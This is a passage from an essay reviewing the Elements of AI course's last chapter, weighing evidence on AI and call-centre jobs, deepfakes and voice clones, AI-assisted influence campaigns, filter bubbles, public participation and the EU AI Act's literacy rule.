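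Language models have largely removed the first bottleneck, since a customer can now describe a problem in ordinary, untidy sentences and get a fluent answer. Reasoning has also improved much, but fluent answers can still be wrong, and a chatbot that gives a customer a false refund policy may cost the company money. Frey and Osborne therefore expected firms to automate simple transactions first and keep people for valuable relationships. Amazon, for example, has human account managers for leading brands but uses AI to negotiate smaller contracts. Frey and Osborne nevertheless predicted that call centre operators would disappear.

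So far, this has not happened. AI can also assist human agents instead of replacing them. In one study that Frey and Osborne cite, agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive. A firm could then handle the same number of enquiries with about 12% fewer agents, which would cut some jobs but leave most of them in place.

In the Philippines, a hub of the industry, call centres and related firms kept growing after 2022, even as chatbots improved. Companies may be moving work to cheaper countries while automating part of it. The course was right that language was holding automation back, but removing that obstacle has not yet eliminated call-centre jobs.

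### The wider evidence on jobs

The overall American unemployment rate stayed low in the years after 2022. But the rate counts only people who are looking for work, and it can stay low while some kinds of job become scarce.

Layoffs that companies blame on AI may overstate or understate its effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or it may stop hiring because of AI without laying anyone off.

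AI is already creating new work, as the course predicts, but some of it is in building data centres, not in research or creative jobs. This work may end when the data centres are finished, and a graphic designer who cannot find a job is unlikely to become an electrician quickly.

Studies that compare occupations disagree. A 2026 review from Brookings, a US research institute, describes payroll data in which employment among older workers hardly varied with their occupation's exposure to AI. A study of government survey data found that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. Job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. Rising interest rates may have started the decline. AI may have added to it later, but how much is still unknown.

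### Education and the sharing of gains

If firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer people, education is only a partial remedy. A broad education helps people apply for more kinds of jobs, including those in parts of the economy that are still growing, but it does not create openings. Learning at work does not help someone who cannot get a first job, and if AI takes over the simple tasks that beginners used to do, young people may finish their education with no way to gain experience. Retraining is better suited to the original worry in the course, that people will lose jobs they already have.

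It is also hard to know which education will stay useful. A student in 2013 who wanted a safe career could have chosen journalism or software based on Frey and Osborne's ranking, and ten years later Frey and Osborne revised their view. This supports the team's preference for broad education over narrow training, but it also casts doubt on their hope that a broad education will not soon become obsolete.

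Shorter hours have a different drawback. If people work fewer hours at the same hourly rate, they earn less. If the law protects their monthly pay, each hour costs the employer more, which is another reason to automate. The policy also depends on two people being able to share one job, which is easier with call-centre shifts than with managing a project.

The course team warns of an "AI elite" who can afford the latest technology, but people with access to an excellent AI system can still lose income because of it. The IMF's *Technology's Bifurcated Bite* warns that when machines can replace workers more easily, wage inequality may grow and more of the income may go to the owners of capital. Owning AI systems may therefore matter more than being able to use them.

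Inequality could also fall. The IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also cites the study of customer service agents with an AI assistant. The newest and least skilled of the 5,000 workers gained the most. If employers shared the gains, incomes could become more equal. However, Frey and Osborne see a disadvantage for experienced workers, because more people can then compete for their jobs. They compare this to Uber's arrival in American cities, where satellite navigation had made knowledge of the streets less valuable. Drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10%.

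In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) argue that governments should steer AI towards tools that make workers more productive, and should distribute the gains. They add that if AI disrupts many more jobs, people may need a source of income other than work. The course's section on work does not discuss this possibility. It recommends an essay on AI and economic inequality, but the section's own remedies all assume that people will keep earning a living from a job.

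## Fake content, online manipulation and the case for informed citizens

Elements of AI covers fabricated evidence more briefly than the other three effects in its last chapter. It points out that people trust a video of a leader announcing a trade war more than a written account of it, although everyone knows that photographs can be doctored. It says AI takes fabrication "to a whole new level" and gives two examples, Face2Face and Lyrebird.

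In 2016, Justus Thies and colleagues presented Face2Face, software that transfers an actor's facial expressions to someone in an existing video, such as a politician on YouTube. It fits a three-dimensional face model to both people, tracks the actor's expression through an ordinary webcam and applies it to the politician's face. It then finds a matching mouth in the politician's own footage and draws the altered face back into the video, fast enough to do this live. Face2Face leaves the voice unchanged, but in 2017 Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, introduced software that learned a voice from a short recording and could then read out any text in it, though it still sounded robotic.

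AI voice clones have largely lost their robotic tone. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played people recordings of real speakers and of AI copies. Listeners thought a copy and the original were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real, they recognised the copies as fake only about 60% of the time. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers on how well people detect fake images, video, audio and text. They found an average accuracy of 55.5%, which they could not distinguish from guessing. Training and software aids raised accuracy to about 65%.

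The course advises people to be critical of what they see, but close attention alone is a poor way to spot fakes. Suppose a listener is right 60% of the time about both real and fake recordings, and 50 recordings in 1,000 are fake. She will flag 30 of the fakes and 380 of the real ones, so only 7% of the recordings she distrusts are fake. General suspicion also helps anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording, an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". It is more useful to check who published a recording first and whether anyone else can confirm it.

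The course treats fakes only as false evidence. A fake sexual image can harm the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake, so better detection would not help that person. The EU has now made companies responsible for preventing this harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains a new ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems that can easily produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The European Parliament added it during the negotiations, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

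### Two influence campaigns

In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had banned the accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The title of its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, refers to the fake organisation and fake journalists that the operators hid behind.

The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for and who wrote much of the center's published material. The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks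 and official denials. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, they also had ChatGPT help with updates for their bosses, and these updates revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to small and midsize publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

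OpenAI could see what the operators typed and count reactions to some of what they published, but could not see whether anyone changed their mind. An outlet with two million followers may have had very few readers for a given article. Still, the mass-produced comments mostly failed, while the material that spread further came from an institution or carried a byline. OpenAI wrote that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

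This does not fit the course's emphasis on faces and voices. The course team assumes that people are warier of written reports than of video, but most of the known fakes here were written, and the most useful fakes were invented people.

### Filter bubbles

A recommendation system can manipulate and mislead people by choosing which true reports they see, and fact-checking will not catch this. Elements of AI notes in its opening chapter that a printed newspaper has the same front page for every reader, while an online one can differ for each. It names filter bubbles, echo chambers and new forms of propaganda as possible consequences. Filter bubbles come up again in the last exercise, but the section on AI's effects on society has no part devoted to them.

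Roos himself gives them much more weight. In a 2021 article from the University of Helsinki, he counts social media bubbles and the change in how people look for information among AI's most profound effects on society. Platforms want people to stay as long as possible, and provocative material holds attention, so the software shows them more of it. Anna-Mari Rusanen, a cognitive scientist at the university, adds that people are lazy about seeking out opinions they disagree with, and the software amplifies this habit. Reducing the effect would currently cost the platforms money.

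If this is right, users should see mostly agreeable material, and seeing less of it should change their attitudes and beliefs. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested both predictions with Meta, Facebook's owner, around the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), they reported that the median American user got about half of what they saw from like-minded sources, about 15% from sources on the other side, and the rest from sources that leaned neither way. In an experiment with over 23,000 users, they then cut like-minded content by about a third for three months. This made no measurable difference to people's hostility towards the other party, the extremity of their views or their belief in false claims.

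Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, which fits Roos's account of the platforms' motives. But they saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change.

Three months is short compared with the years participants had already spent on these platforms, and everyone around them kept the usual feed. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place during part of the study, so the ranked feed may have contained less misinformation than usual. Averages over American users also can't show what happens to a small group drawn to extremism, or in a country like Myanmar. The university's article blames false news on Facebook for escalating the persecution of Myanmar's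 Rohingya minority into genocide. That explanation omits the army that carried out the persecution, but United Nations investigators found in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds for ten days before the 2024 election. This shifted feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Germain Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports that users who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks in 2023 became more conservative on several current issues. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the activists they had found through it. That may also help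 explain why Meta's users did not change when researchers removed their ranked feed.

The evidence does not support the idea that filter bubbles are driving most users apart, at least in the United States. The study by Gauthier and colleagues suggests a different problem, because the ranked feed moved people towards one side instead of confirming what each already thought. A company whose feed can do this has political power over its users, even if the effect is unintended.

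### The argument for informed citizens

The course ends by arguing that citizens need to understand AI. It says that how well society adapts to AI depends on political decisions, so people should make them democratically, through regulation in which everyone has an equal say. Experts will always know more than the average citizen, but citizens should be able to judge what experts tell them. They can do that only if knowledge about the technology is freely available.

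Roos made much the same case in a 2019 interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*. He said that good decisions need broad public discussion, and that "if some populations are poorly represented, this discussion is not possible". He also saw the EU as a necessary counterweight to companies and regimes with little interest in human rights.

The strongest part of the argument is the claim that the main decisions are political. An engineer can calculate how much accuracy a statistics office loses for a given level of privacy, but not how much a country should give up. Scholars outside the course have reached similar views. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues in *The Means of Prediction* that the important conflicts over AI are between people, not between people and machines, and that those affected by an algorithm's decisions need a say in them. *How AI Is Political*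 likens AI to traffic infrastructure, which helps many people but can also hold others back, for instance if they can't get to a suitable job. On this view, AI can strengthen democracy, but only if people work to make that happen.

Giving people an equal say over AI is harder, because a voter in Finland has no vote in the countries where most of the large AI companies are based. Roos argues that laws must reach beyond the national level and that the EU has enough power to make a difference. The EU gives the Finnish voter a small amount of influence, but companies can afford lobbyists.

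The last step is the weakest, because free knowledge is necessary but not enough. People also need time and a reason to learn, and some way to act on what they know.

### Whether the basics help with policy

One could object that a citizen who understands neural networks is no better at judging a law on them. Two of the university's own computer scientists know the technology far better than any graduate of the course, yet they disagree about EU regulation. Roos credits it with real achievements, while Petri Myllymäki complains that the EU has a reputation for banning everything and lets China and the United States take the lead. Their disagreement is about what bans achieve and what Europe can risk losing.

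Some policy questions also depend on how people behave around the technology. Many proposals require a human to approve an automated decision. According to an AlgorithmWatch report cited in the university's article, Polish unemployment officials changed fewer than one in a hundred of the decisions that software proposed to them. Either the software was excellent or the officials had stopped checking. The Bayes rule won't help much in finding out which it was, because that requires looking at how the office works.

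Basic knowledge can still help people reject bad arguments, even when it isn't enough to decide between good ones. Someone who has learned how a system picks up patterns from data will not accept a company's assurance that its hiring tool is fair because it isn't given the applicant's gender. She can also ask what data the system learned from and who checked the results. This benefit is modest, but it is close to what the course promises, the ability to evaluate experts rather than replace them. The policy part would need more material on institutions than the last chapter contains.

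### Who takes part

By Roos's own standard, it matters who is missing from the discussion. The course is free and open to beginners in many languages, and its share of women is high for computer science. These are achievements, but groups can be left out for reasons other than gender, and sign-up totals and the share of women don't measure how many learners are poor, old or without much schooling.

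Experience with other free online courses is discouraging. John Hansen and Justin Reich (2015) studied 68 courses from Harvard and MIT and found that Americans from richer and better-educated neighbourhoods were more likely to sign up. Among those who did, young people with better-educated parents were more likely to earn a certificate. Elements of AI is easier than most of those courses and may do better. The University of Helsinki's course on the ethics of AI, which Rusanen coordinates, mainly attracted middle managers, who are useful to teach but already decide whether their organisations should adopt AI.

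Fewer people have also finished the course than some accounts suggest. The university's 2021 article reported over half a million completions, and a policy brief by Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, reports over a million. Both figures are probably sign-ups, since a million completions would require five million sign-ups at the Czech completion rate.

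Defenders of the course can answer that it does not have to reach everyone directly, since a librarian or trade union official who finishes it can explain the subject to others. This is plausible, but if most people who finish already follow technology news, the course may widen the knowledge gap it was meant to close.

### Who is responsible

Teaching the public may also shift responsibility away from companies. If everyone has learned to spot fakes and guard their data, people who are fooled or tracked can seem solely to blame.

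Roos clearly does not want this. In 2021 he said that self-regulation by companies was not enough, and that environmental law would never have advanced if governments had left it to the oil and gas industry. The course likewise calls for strict penalties for privacy violations. Its advice on fake content is weaker on this point because it relies on citizens to be critical and on researchers to build better detectors, and places no demands on the companies whose tools make the fakes or whose platforms spread them. People do badly in detection experiments, so individual vigilance is least able to replace regulation here.

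Myllymäki, who dislikes bans, also wants rules here. He argues that it is unfair to let people believe 10,000 others agree with them when all the messages come from one piece of software. Readers of a comment section can't check this themselves, but a platform can at least look for accounts that behave alike.

### What a public course achieves

Sign-ups and certificates do not show whether a course makes people more active citizens. A smaller American course with a similar aim gives some idea of the effect. *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes five 90-minute sessions in which a small group learns together, without a teacher, about algorithms, bias and the public's role in governing AI. In one exercise, participants write down recipes for chicken noodle soup and discuss whose is best, which depends on whether they are thinking of a parent, a chef or a café owner.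 In another, they examine software that a fictional child protection agency uses to predict which children are at risk.

The researchers surveyed two groups of librarians and other staff at New York University, 15 people in one and 26 in the other. Twelve people in the first group and 18 in the second filled in the questionnaire both before and after. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10 in the first group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in the second. Most still called their grasp of algorithms fuzzy or moderate.

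These results come from small groups of volunteers who rated themselves, with no comparison group. People who have just spent more than seven hours on a subject will usually feel they know more about it, whether or not they do. The comments about politics are more interesting. One participant had not thought much about regulation before. Several asked for concrete steps that ordinary people could take, and the researchers now propose a module on this. One planned to deal with a public problem individually, by limiting the number of devices collecting personal data. Two participants went on to lead the course for the second group. The researchers did not measure whether anyone later contacted a politician, joined a consultation or challenged an automated decision.

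Elements of AI, unlike most courses, could recruit enough learners to test whether it leads people to take part in public decisions about technology. Its organisers could let half of a group of new learners start at once, ask the other half to wait a year, and then compare how many in each half had taken part in such a decision. If 10% would do so without the course, one learner in five finishes, and finishing raises the figure by five percentage points, the two halves would differ by only one point. The organisers would need about 15,000 people in each half to detect that difference reliably.

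### The EU's literacy rule

EU law addresses AI literacy, but mainly for people at work. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has obliged organisations that provide AI systems or use them professionally to address their staff's AI literacy. At first, they had to ensure a "sufficient level" as far as they could. The European Commission then proposed to drop the duty on companies and have public authorities encourage training instead, but the European Parliament rejected this proposal in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

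The compromise took effect on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff, and others who operate AI on their behalf, develop AI literacy. They must still consider what these people already know, how they will use the system and whom they will use it on. But they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Separate, stricter rules cover the people who oversee high-risk systems.

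Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, achieves what Article 4 requires. They note that companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, while the law is meant to ensure that they understand how systems fail and cause harm. An employee can write very good prompts and still not notice when the answer is wrong. Velasco and colleagues advise against certificates for now because researchers lack a well-tested way to measure AI literacy across countries.

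Velasco and colleagues place Elements of AI at the lowest of three levels, the general awareness that everyone in an organisation should have. People who use AI in their jobs would need training on their particular system, and those who oversee high-risk systems would need to know when to override them. A company could reasonably start with the course. But a company has little reason to teach its staff how to argue for stricter laws on its own products, which is part of the course's purpose.

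The Act's definition of AI literacy is broader than the training duty in Article 4. The definition includes "affected persons", such as an applicant rejected by a hiring system, and covers awareness of the harm AI can cause. Article 4 requires the employer to train the recruiter who uses the system, but it doesn't require anyone to teach the applicant, whose only available instruction may be a free public course.
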